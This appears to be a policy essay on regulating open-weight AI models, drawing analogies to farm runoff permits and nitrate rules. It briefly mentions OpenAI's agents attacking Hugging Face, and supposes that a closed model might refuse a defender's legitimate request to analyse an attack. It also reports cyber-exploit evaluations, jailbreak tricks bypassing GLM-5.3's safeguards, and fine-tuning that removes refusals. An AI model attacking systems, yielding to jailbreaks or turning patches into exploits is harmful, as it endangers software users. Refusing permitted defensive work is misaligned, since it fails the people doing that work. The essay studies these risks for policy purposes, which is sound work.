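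An open model that is only a few months behind closed models can be much weaker. In July AISI and CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models gained full control of the target system in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. The gap was this large because closed models had improved sharply in the spring. Closed models have since improved further. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If the lag in months stays about the same, an open model should be able to do this in the first half of 2027.

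For criminals, the practical gap is smaller than the measured one. The institutes tested the closed US models without the safeguards that the public versions have, to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. A criminal may find a somewhat weaker model that always helps more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5, a closed model, and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one. At those prices, $1,000 buys 80 attempts with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an attacker aims each attempt at a different poorly defended business, the cheaper model could do more total damage even though it fails on harder targets.

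### What does one release add?

Criminals had tools before any given model came out. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters steal $10,000 each in a year with the tools they have, for a total of $10 million. After a new open model appears, 1,200 fraudsters steal $11,000 each in a year, for a total of $13.2 million. The model's marginal harm is the $3.2 million increase, even if the fraudsters use it in every theft. If another developer would have released an equally good model five months later anyway, the marginal harm is only five months of that increase, or about $1.3 million.

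This reasoning can mislead when applied to many developers at once. If ten labs plan to release similar models, each can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, because the other nine will go ahead anyway. Together they still add the full $3.2 million a year. Similarly, a farmer can truthfully say that one field adds almost nothing to the nitrogen in the Mississippi. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one developer's decision, but a government writing a rule for all developers should compare a world with such models to one without them.

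To estimate marginal risk, researchers can run a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with only a search engine. They can also compare the model's test results with those of older models, or look for a rise in real incidents after the model's release. Trials are slow, so the model is often out of date by the time the results arrive. Tests measure what the model is able to do but not whether anyone will use it that way. Incident counts are affected by many other changes, and they usually don't identify which model a criminal used.

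*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, sets out the steps for a complete estimate of the risk from open models. Researchers should name a specific threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and give evidence of the risk that open models add. They should then consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. The studies the paper reviewed rarely did all of this, which helps explain why people on both sides could cite research.

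### Do open weights add much harm?

Those who think open models add a lot of risk can point to sexual images of children. An offender can train an open model on photographs of a particular child and produce unlimited sexual images of that child, with no company to block the requests. Search engines and photo editors offered no comparable ability, so the marginal risk is large even though many open image models already exist.

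For hacking, the best evidence comes from an experiment by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it often publishes the corrected code before users receive the update, which shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues gave these corrections to GLM-5.3, which identified the flaws and wrote working attacks against six recent versions of Firefox. A user only had to visit a malicious website for the attacker to read files on their computer. Developing the attacks took about $1,000 of computing, and Firefox has about 200 million users.

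In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

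The opposing argument is that attacks need much more than a capable model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding the flaw in the Firefox example is one of several steps, and an attacker still has to set up the malicious website. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden leap in risk.

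Defenders also benefit from open models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. With an open model, defenders can search their own code for flaws without sending it to another company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defense, according to The Decoder. A closed model might have refused to analyze the attack, because its safeguards can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers.

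Lambert became less confident in October. Security researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that month that people called it "Black October", and thieves may have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The implications for open weights are unclear, because many disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, cryptocurrency exchanges suffered large thefts long before AI, and closed models can find flaws too. Lambert still mostly agreed with the original argument but thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

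The case that open-weight models cause large marginal harm is strong for sexual images and unsettled for hacking. A few weeks without reported attacks after a release are weak evidence either way, since a careful criminal may need months to plan an attack and victims may not notice it for months more. The evidence should get much better in the next year, because open models have only just reached the abilities that worried governments in April.

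### How does misuse compare with runoff?

Legal scholars have borrowed from pollution law before. In *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), Dennis Hirsch argued that companies that misuse personal data impose costs on other people much as polluters do, and that some newer environmental tools, such as fees and negotiated agreements, might suit privacy better than rigid rules. Omri Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2019) looks at harm to society as a whole, which a contract between a company and its customer can't prevent, and considers limits on data collection, a tax, and liability for leaks. Both papers are mainly about companies, and a company that gathers data on millions of customers is easy to find, so their proposals fit the regulation of factories better than that of open-weight models.

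Farms and open-weight deployers are both far too numerous to inspect individually, and the average farm or deployer causes very little harm.

Model deployers are harder to trace than farms. Regulators may not know how much nitrogen a farm contributes, but they know where the farm is and who owns it, and the farm can't move. A deployer can be anonymous, work from another country and switch servers overnight. Police catch some offenders through payments, accounts or seized computers, but this takes far more work than looking up the owner of a field, and it usually happens after someone has been hurt.

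Like fertilizer, open-weight models have legitimate uses. Farmers use fertilizer to grow food, and banning it would do far more harm than the runoff does. People use open-weight models to keep data private, to adapt a model to an unusual task, or to build on something that its developer can't change or withdraw. Researchers use them to study how models work. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models specifically, so nobody can yet compare these benefits with the harms in dollars. But most users do nothing wrong, and a rule that treats them all as suspects would do substantial harm.

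Intent is a bigger difference. A farmer doesn't want nitrogen in the river and gains nothing from it, whereas someone who makes a fake sexual image wants that result. Grants and advice can persuade some farmers but won't persuade a blackmailer. They could persuade careless deployers, such as the people who left their Ollama servers open or those who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for something harmless. But the public is much more willing to punish blackmail than plowing, which makes it easier to pass laws against deliberate misuse, including the recent bans on tools for making sexual deepfakes.

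Most harm from models also accumulates differently. A river can absorb some nitrogen, so one farm's runoff might do no damage if the other farms stopped theirs. A single fake sexual image can badly hurt the person it shows, whatever anyone else does. A regulator can add up these harms to see how big the problem is, but because each is serious on its own, there is no safe level comparable to a pollution budget.

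Some harms do build up the way nitrogen does, and runoff is a very good comparison for the loss of trust that fakes cause. The IWF describes offenders who claim that genuine photographs of abuse are AI-made. One realistic fake hardly affects whether a jury believes a photograph, but millions might. Analysts already have trouble telling real photographs from fakes, and often recognize a fake only because they know the victim. Junk reports of software flaws, fake reviews and scam calls could similarly lead people to stop trusting genuine reports, reviews and calls.

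Fertilizer also gets used up, so farmers have to buy more each year, and regulators can estimate from sales records how much goes onto the land. A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing, leaves no sales record and can produce any number of outputs. The only natural limit is the cost of computing, which is falling.

Both kinds of damage last a long time, but nitrogen eventually leaves groundwater if farmers stop adding it, whereas model weights don't decay. How long a released model stays dangerous depends on its use. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as programmers fix them, but a model that makes abuse images stays just as harmful because no similar fix can protect the victims. Offenders complained in 2023 that the maker of a popular image generator had made its new version harder to misuse, but nothing stopped them from keeping the old one.

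Farm runoff is easier to trace to a region than harm from open-weight models. If a bay is short of oxygen, its regulators know which rivers feed it and can ask the states upstream for help. With model misuse, the victim's location doesn't show where the person responsible is. A fraudster may be on another continent, under a government that doesn't cooperate, while a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be at the same school. A school or a local court can deal with the teenager fairly easily but can't do much about the fraudster.

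### What if one user can cause a disaster?

Fertilizer does nearly all of its damage through ordinary use on many farms. But in 1995 Timothy McVeigh used ammonium nitrate fertilizer in the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, and better farming practices would not have prevented that attack. Open-weight models may likewise do harm both through widespread ordinary use and through rare, deliberate attacks.

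The main fears are hacking of essential services and help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to their new closed models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make such weapons. Open models have since matched the general ability of those closed models, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards. This makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that open models could help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't prove that they can. Developers may have kept the most dangerous material out of the training data, and laboratory work takes skills that a model can't supply.

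Two hypothetical models with a million users each show why averages mislead here.

| | Many small harms | One rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 10,000 users each cause $1,000 of harm every year | Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one user causes $10 billion of harm |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average per user | $10 | $10 |
| Most likely harm in a given year | About $10 million | Nothing |
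| Harm if 90 percent of users follow a safety rule | Perhaps $1 million, if harmful users comply as often as others | Probably unchanged, because that one user won't comply |

A regulator who looks only at average harm would treat the two models alike. With the model that causes many small harms, partial success is worthwhile, because stopping half of the harmful users removes about half of the harm. Runoff works the same way, at least until the river is clean enough. With the other model, the regulator has to stop the one user who would cause the disaster, keep the dangerous ability out of the model, or make the disaster harder to cause even with the model's help. Persuading hundreds of thousands of careful users to be more careful achieves almost nothing.

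A clean record is also weaker evidence when the harm is a rare disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, ten years will pass without one about 99 percent of the time. Even if the chance were 1 in 10, this would still happen about 35 percent of the time. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The models available up to then were also much less capable than today's, so their record is even weaker evidence of what today's models could do.

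## Can small deployers be given permits?

In the 1970s the EPA argued in court that there were too many small polluters to give each one a permit. It lost and adopted the general permit, which is an obvious candidate for covering people who alter open-weight models or offer them to the public.

### One permit for thousands of polluters

In 1973 EPA exempted several groups of point sources from the permit requirement, including all those in forestry, most in farming, and storm drains that carried only rainwater. An environmental group sued. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Douglas M. Costle* (1977), EPA told the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that forestry might have more than 300,000 point sources and that there were about 100,000 storm sewers. It also argued that a permit needs an exact limit, and that nobody can set one for runoff because runoff depends on the weather.

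Judge Leventhal answered that a permit doesn't need to set a numerical limit. It can forbid practices that make the pollution worse, or just require the holder to measure and report the discharge. One permit can also cover a class of polluters in an area. Leventhal thought such a permit was better than an exemption, even if the two looked alike at first. People tend to forget about a problem once it is exempt, whereas a permit lasts at most five years, after which the agency has to review the problem.

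To issue a general permit, EPA or a state drafts one set of terms and takes public comments. Polluters then join by sending in a form called a notice of intent. They can usually start discharging without further review, according to Gaba's article in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. When Gaba wrote, EPA had counted more than 300 general permits.

General permits take little work to issue because nobody examines each applicant, but this caused a problem when they were used for city stormwater. Congress required permits for the storm drains of larger cities in 1987, and EPA extended the requirement to thousands of smaller systems in 1999. A city with such a permit has to deal with mud from building sites and oil that residents pour down the drain, so it answers for the conduct of many people. EPA let the smaller cities choose their own measures and begin once they had filed a notice.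 In *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), the Ninth Circuit ruled that this amounted to letting cities regulate themselves, and that officials had to review each city's proposal. A general permit therefore saves the most work when everyone it covers can follow the same instructions.

### Who has to apply?

Courts have limited EPA's power to make large livestock operations apply for permits, even though these operations are point sources under the Clean Water Act. In 2003 EPA required all of them to apply unless they could show that they had no potential to discharge. The Second Circuit struck this down in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2005) because the Act covers only actual discharges. EPA then required operations to apply if they "propose to discharge", and the Fifth Circuit rejected most of that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. EPA* (2011).

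An operation that discharges still needs a permit. But each operation decides for itself whether it discharges, and EPA has to catch those that decide wrongly. By EPA's recent counts, fewer than a third of roughly 21,000 large operations have permits. Some of the others may discharge nothing, but EPA has little information about them because they never applied.

An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring a permit for an activity that officials can see, such as offering a modified model to the public. If it required permits only from deployers whose models cause harm, regulators would have the same problem EPA has with livestock.

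Permit rules also encourage people to look for ways around them. Maui County, Hawaii, pumped treated sewage into wells, and the sewage traveled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. The county argued that it needed no permit because the pollution did not go straight from a pipe into the ocean. In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a polluter needs a permit for the "functional equivalent of a direct discharge". The most important factors are usually how long the pollution takes to arrive and how far it travels, but the Court listed others, such as how much the pollution changes on the way. The Court worried that under the county's reading, a pipe's owner could avoid needing a permit by moving the end of the pipe a few yards back from the shore. It also rejected the lower court's broader test, which required a permit whenever the pollution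 was fairly traceable to the source, because that could have covered pollution that took decades to arrive.

AI developers could get around rules in a similar way. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a developer that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to do it. A functional test would treat the subsidiary's training as the developer's own. It would not attribute to the developer changes that a stranger makes to the model a year later, and a test that did might make every developer responsible for every later use. Companies also can't always tell in advance how a functional test will apply to them.

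### Two schemes that reached farms

California's own water law, passed in 1969, lets the state regulate discharges from farmland. Under the California State Water Board's *Irrigated Lands Regulatory Program*, regional boards issue orders that work much like general permits. The more than 29,000 farm operations that have enrolled must keep records, attend training, test their drinking water wells and write water and nitrogen plans.

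Coalitions of growers monitor the water, collect members' reports and help members comply. Maven's Notebook's *WATER BOARDS* (2020) reports that 14 coalitions cover the Central Valley, which has about three quarters of the state's irrigated land. One of them, the Sacramento Valley Water Quality Coalition, has enrolled nearly 8,500 members. The regional board can therefore deal with 14 organizations for most purposes. A grower can also enroll alone, but the Central Valley Water Board's *ILRP Regulatory Information & Adopted WDRs* says this will probably cost more. Growers without regulatory coverage can be fined up to $1,000 a day.

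Farms pay little to take part. The state charged groups $1.42 an acre in 2024, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Annual Agricultural and Irrigated Lands Fee Schedule* (2024). Coalitions add their own costs, and an older notice, the Almond Board of California's *State Again Increases Water Quality Fees*, puts the total at just under $2 to $7 an acre. At the top rate, a 200-acre farm would pay $1,400 a year. Even so, many farms were slow to join. The California State Water Board's *Regulate Irrigated Lands* (2010) estimated that 28,421 operations were in the program and 8,281 were not.

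It is much harder to show that the water has improved. The Second Statewide Agricultural Expert Panel (2026) recommends judging farms by the nitrogen they apply minus the nitrogen that leaves in the crop. If a grower applies 250 pounds to an acre and the harvest contains 150, the other 100 may end up in groundwater. On the Central Coast, regulators estimate that groundwater is safe if the difference stays below about 50 pounds an acre each year. But the panel suggested starting an enforceable limit there at 500 pounds, because at least 80 percent of growers can already meet that. It would treat the stricter levels as targets, with no penalties for missing them. The Central Coast board adopted limits in 2021, but the state board sent them back for reconsideration in 2023.

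Many wells in both regions still exceed the drinking water standard for nitrate. Some of that nitrate is old, so this doesn't prove that the program has failed. After more than twenty years, though, its clearest achievement is that officials now know how much nitrogen growers report using on each crop, which they need to know to set sensible limits.

New Zealand went further at Lake Taupo, its largest lake, by giving each farm its own nitrogen limit. *Nitrogen Trading in Lake Taupo* (Duhon, McDonald and Kerr, 2015) describes the scheme. The regional council estimates each farm's nitrogen losses with a computer model called Overseer, which uses facts an inspector can check, such as the number of animals and the amount of fertilizer. The council ran the model on each farm's records for 2001 to 2005 and set the limit at the farm's highest estimated annual loss. Farmers who want to exceed their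 limit must buy allowances from others in the catchment.

The scheme was designed for only about 180 properties, and it was expensive. Working out a farm's limit cost an estimated NZ$2,500 to NZ$10,000, and a public trust covered that cost for larger farms. Farmers then paid NZ$1,000 to NZ$1,500 for their permits, plus an annual fee. Officials planned one or two visits a year to the farms with the highest risk of breaking their limits. The trust also had about NZ$80 million to buy back a fifth of the allowances, or roughly NZ$440,000 for every property in the scheme.

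*Water quality of Lake Taupō and its catchment to 2020* (Vant and Hadfield, 2023) reports that the Lake Taupō Protection Trust met its goal and that landowners turned 6,675 hectares of pasture into forest. The lake has stayed clear, but the nitrogen that rivers carry into it still rose by an estimated 5 to 7 percent over twenty years, because some groundwater takes decades to reach the streams. The trust's *Annual Report* (2024) records that every landowner who had sold allowances to it kept within the limits that year. Generous limits made this easier. In early checks, many farms were about 10 percent below their limits without having changed anything, according to Duhon and colleagues.

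Neither scheme would be easy to apply to AI, because deployers are much harder to find than farms. Taupo also had a model that estimated pollution reasonably well from observable facts. The nearest equivalent for AI might combine a service's number of users with the share of harmful requests it carries out in tests, but nobody has shown that this measure predicts actual harm.

### What have governments and researchers proposed for modifiers?

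The European Union already has a rule for modifiers. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the added training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That provider must document the changes, summarize the added training data and have a copyright policy. If the original is one of the most capable models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

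Removing a model's safeguards takes far less training than that. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a modifier becomes a provider at 1.1 × 10^24. By the rule of thumb from earlier, training it on 10 million tokens of examples in which it obeys harmful requests takes 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations, which is about 1/500,000 of the threshold. Small amounts of training can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving a finished model helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

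The EU's AI Office expects the rule to cover very few modifiers. This spares thousands of harmless modifiers the paperwork, but it also exempts Firm D, the five-person company that trains Lab B's model not to refuse requests.

Williams and colleagues suggest regulating modifiers according to what they did to the model. Their rule would apply only if the original model is itself regulated. It would cover a modifier who knowingly weakened the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if there was another reason, such as a warning from the developer, to think the change had created an unacceptable risk. Covered modifiers would have to register, describe the changes and their purpose, and show either that the risk is acceptable or that they have dealt with it. Williams and colleagues recommend this only if harm continues after governments have tried voluntary guidance and rules for the original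 developers.

This would cover Firm D, at least in principle. But it would not cover anyone who alters Lab C's model, which is too small for Lab C to be regulated. It would also leave out deployers who run a model unchanged, even if the model never had safeguards. People who weaken safeguards by accident would probably escape too, because they wouldn't know they had done it.

Other drafts include small modifiers in their definitions but give them few duties. The draft bill *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) counts anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights as a developer, but its main duties fall on companies with at least 25 million monthly users or $1 billion in research spending, and on those that make language models for children. Ball prefers to leave the rest to the courts, believing that ordinary negligence law adapts to new technology better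 than licensing does.

China has the closest thing to a registry of deployers. Since August 2023, its rules have required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. Apps built on an already filed model can use a simpler local registration. The agency counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and 105 apps registered locally that year. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so a democracy would not want to copy all of it. The small numbers suggest that the system mainly reaches established companies, and it doesn't cover people who run a model privately.

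A general permit like those used in the United States could be much lighter. Anyone offering an altered open-weight model to the public would file a short notice with a name, a contact address, the original model and a description of the changes. Everyone would accept the same terms, such as blocking sexual images of real people, answering complaints within a day and reporting serious misuse. Officials would not approve applicants individually. If each deployer instead wrote its own safety plan and officials reviewed it, as the Ninth Circuit required for cities' plans, 50,000 plans at two hours each would occupy about 60 people full-time for a year.

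Such a permit would cover Firm D and people who alter Lab C's model, because it depends on the service offered, not on the size of the original model. It would miss private users, people who pass altered files to one another, and services that hide their owners or operate from abroad. In the United States it would also need a new law, since no statute forbids serving a model without a permit.

### Would only honest deployers sign up?

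One objection to permits is that people who use a model for blackmail will not file a notice, so nearly all the cost would fall on people who were doing no harm. If 50,000 deployers each spent $500 a year on fees and paperwork, the total would be $25 million a year. Williams and colleagues add that such costs burden small firms the most. Some may leave the market to larger companies, and others may ignore the rules because they don't expect anyone to check.

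The objection is strong if a permit only collects names, but weaker if its terms change what careless deployers do. A permit requirement would also make it easier to act against unregistered deployers. Today, an official usually has to show that someone broke a law with the deployer's model or that the service caused harm. Under a permit requirement, the official would only have to show that the service is open to the public and isn't registered.

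How much this helps depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors who each work 200 days a year, for a total of 4,000 days. Examining a large lab takes 100 days, and examining a small deployer takes four. Each inspection has an even chance of finding a violation if there is one. A lab saves $5 million a year by skipping required precautions, and a deployer saves $20,000. A purely self-interested company will comply only if the expected fine is larger than what it saves:

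fine needed = savings from violating ÷ chance of getting caught

The table shows what happens if the regulator puts all its inspectors on one group.

| | 10 labs | 50,000 deployers | 2,000 deployers with complaints against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inspections of each company | 4 a year | 1 every 50 years | 1 every 2 years |
| Chance of catching a violation in a year | 94% | 1% | 25% |
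| Savings from violating | $5 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Fine needed | $5.3 million | $2 million | $80,000 |

A large lab can easily pay $5.3 million, but a five-person firm can't pay $2 million. If the firm has only $100,000, a larger fine deters it no more than a $100,000 fine would. With a 1 percent chance of losing that amount, its expected penalty is $1,000, which is less than it gains by violating. To deter the firm with a fine it could pay, the regulator would have to raise the chance of catching it to 20 percent. That would mean inspecting 40 percent of deployers every year, which would take 400 inspectors instead of 20.

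Heavier fines are a poor substitute for inspectors. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of punishment.

The last column is more promising. If complaints from victims or security researchers point to 2,000 suspicious services, and the worst offenders are among them, an $80,000 fine can be enough with the same 20 inspectors. Checking whether a website is registered takes minutes instead of four days. Suppose officials find 60 percent of unregistered sites, after an average of 60 days. At California's maximum of $1,000 a day for farms without coverage, the expected fine would be 0.6 × $60,000, or $36,000, well above the $20,000 that the firm saves. Officials would need help from a foreign firm's host or payment company if the firm ignored the fine,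 and website checks would not find someone who runs a model at home.

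## Do rules of conduct work without permits?

A government can also skip registration and tell people what they must or must not do. Rules of conduct apply even to people who would never file a notice, but someone still has to find out who breaks them. Water regulators have tried both paying farmers to follow good practices and requiring them to do so. The requirements worked best in Denmark, where officials could check farmers' reports against other people's records.

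### What is a best management practice?

The usual conduct standard for runoff is the best management practice, a way of working that should reduce pollution. A common example is a strip of grass or trees between a field and a stream. The plants slow the water so that soil settles out, and microbes in the damp ground turn some of the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas. Farmers can also grow a winter cover crop to take up leftover nitrogen, or store manure until their crops can use it.

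Practices are easier to check than pollution. In 2015 Minnesota passed a law requiring planted strips averaging 50 feet wide along most of its lakes and rivers. Officials can look for the strips on aerial photographs, and the state has reported about 98 percent compliance.

But a strip can meet the legal standard and do little to clean the water. In a 2007 review of field studies, Paul Mayer and colleagues found that strips varied widely in how much nitrogen they removed, and that those wider than 50 meters removed it more reliably than those under 25. Minnesota's are about 15 meters wide. If a tile drain runs beneath the strip, nitrate flows through the pipe and bypasses the plants.

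Most American farmers can choose whether to adopt such practices. The Environmental Quality Incentives Program, a large federal subsidy, generally pays up to 75 percent of the cost. A farmer who plants a strip still gives up cropland, mostly for the benefit of people downstream, so GAO's finding of low adoption isn't surprising. Iowa relies almost entirely on voluntary adoption. In 2018 Christopher Jones and colleagues reported that the five-year average amount of nitrate that rivers carried out of the state had been above the 2003 level for ten straight years.

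### Binding rules for farms

In 1990 Congress took a firmer approach for the coasts. It told coastal states to adopt practices to control runoff from farms, logging and towns, and to back them with "enforceable policies and mechanisms". In 1998 EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which jointly run the program, relaxed that requirement by letting a state rely on voluntary practices if it had some legal power to compel them when necessary.

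A state that falls short loses part of its federal grants. The agencies first imposed this penalty on Oregon, after finding in 2015, when the law was 25 years old, that the state's logging rules did too little to protect streams. The agencies judge states mainly by which programs the states adopt, and no good national estimate exists of how much pollution the coastal program has prevented.

The European Union's Nitrates Directive of 1991 binds farmers more directly. Each country must identify areas that drain into waters polluted with nitrate, or apply the rules to its whole territory. Farmers there may not spread fertilizer in certain seasons, must have enough storage for their manure, and may generally spread no more than 170 kilograms of nitrogen from manure per hectare each year. If a government does too little, the European Commission can sue it. In 2018, the EU's top court ruled against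 Germany for failing to tighten its rules even though its own measurements showed they weren't working.

The directive's results are modest. In 2014, Gerard Velthof and colleagues used a computer model to estimate that nitrogen leaching and runoff in the EU in 2008 were 16 percent lower than they would have been without the directive. The Commission found in its own review that 14.1 percent of groundwater monitoring stations exceeded the limit of 50 milligrams of nitrate per liter in 2016–2019, up slightly from 13.2 percent in the previous four years. Nitrate from earlier years accounts for some of this. Many of the rules are also hard to check. For example, an inspector would have to visit at the right time to see a farmer spreading manure out of season.

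### Why could Denmark check its farms?

Denmark gives each farm a nitrogen quota for the year. Officials set a standard amount per hectare for each crop and soil type, and a farm's quota is the sum over its fields:

quota = area of each crop × standard amount for that crop, added up

Only a fixed share of the nitrogen in manure counts toward the quota, because crops can't use all of it. Suppose a farm grows 100 hectares of wheat with a standard amount of 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, so its quota is 18,000 kilograms. Its pigs produce manure containing 10,000 kilograms of nitrogen, of which 75 percent, or 7,500 kilograms, counts. That leaves 10,500 kilograms for purchased fertilizer. If suppliers report selling the farm fertilizer containing 13,000 kilograms of nitrogen and none of it is left in storage, officials can calculate that the farm is 2,500 kilograms over without visiting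 a field.

They can do so because each figure also appears in other records. Suppliers report their fertilizer sales, farmers who hand over manure and those who receive it both report the transfer, and Denmark keeps registers of livestock and of the fields for which farmers claim subsidies. A farmer who wants to cheat usually needs a false entry in someone else's records too. Farmers also have a reason to register, because unregistered buyers pay a tax on the nitrogen in fertilizer.

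From the late 1990s, Denmark set the quotas about 10 percent below the most profitable amount for farmers, and by 2015 the gap was close to 20 percent. Tommy Dalgaard and colleagues found in 2014 that the country's nitrogen surplus (nitrogen brought onto farms minus nitrogen sold in their products) had fallen over 30 years from about 170 kilograms per hectare to under 100. The amount leaching from the soil below crops had halved.

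The quotas were only partly responsible, since Denmark also required cover crops and better manure storage. The tight quotas cost farmers money, and farmers complained that their wheat was losing protein. In 2016 the government began raising the quotas back to the most profitable level. Nearly all of Denmark's coastal waters still fall short of good ecological condition. Even so, the Danish quotas are the strongest case for conduct rules on farms. They depended on checking what farmers bought, which is much easier than checking what they did in their fields.

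### Which rules bind AI users whatever model they run?

Several laws forbid harmful acts with AI without asking how large the model was or who trained it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | How breaches come to light | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Suppliers and deployers | Supplying systems meant to make fake nudes or child abuse images, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it; using a system for that purpose | Complaints, tests of public services | Requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta |
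| US Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes; online platforms | Publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent; failing to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Victims' reports | First conviction in 2026 |
| UK tool offense | Anyone | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool built to produce child abuse images | Undercover police, seized devices | Too new to judge |
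| Fraud and computer-crime law | Anyone | Deceiving people for money; breaking into computers | Victims, banks, computer logs | Many prosecutions, but few compared with the number of crimes |

An EU ban that has applied since December 2, 2026 covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a supplier breaks the ban by offering a system intended for making such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation.

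For open-weight models, who is responsible depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. If a downloaded image model will undress the person in a photograph on request, its developer needs safeguards. But many sexual deepfakes come from LoRA add-ons, small files trained on pictures of one person. If regulators consider adding one a significant modification, responsibility probably shifts from the original developer to whoever made or shared the add-on, though it's unclear whether such a file is an "AI system". The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

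In April, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch asked lawmakers in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) not to hold open-source developers who take precautions liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final European Union law partly does this. When people get around a system's safeguards, its supplier must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the law mentions open-source releases as an example. This is fair to open-source developers because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

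The AI Act also exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its guidelines on a different part of the Act, according to Conventus Law. For example, someone who posts a deepfake of a local mayor to criticize the mayor's policies can't rely on it. A teenager who makes a fake nude at home and shows nobody may well be exempt, although national criminal law can still apply.

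National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that on the first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta, under a separate law on online platforms, what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still up that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which had apparently gone offline, was subject to Estonian law. The count comes from research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement. Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October.

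One day is far too short to test the ban, but its fines may be a lasting weakness. For large companies, the maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two. A nudification site with revenue of €1 million a year therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of doing business. Shutting down the site would hurt them more, if regulators can reach it.

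European regulators had some power before the ban. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred the nudification service Clothoff from processing Italian users' personal data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025).

**The Take It Down Act**, a US law signed in May 2025, covers publishing. Someone who posts a fake nude of a neighbor faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, but making the image and keeping it on a home computer doesn't break this law. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. In the first conviction, in 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty to charges that included publishing fake sexual images. He had used them to harass women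 he knew, so there were victims who could go to the police.

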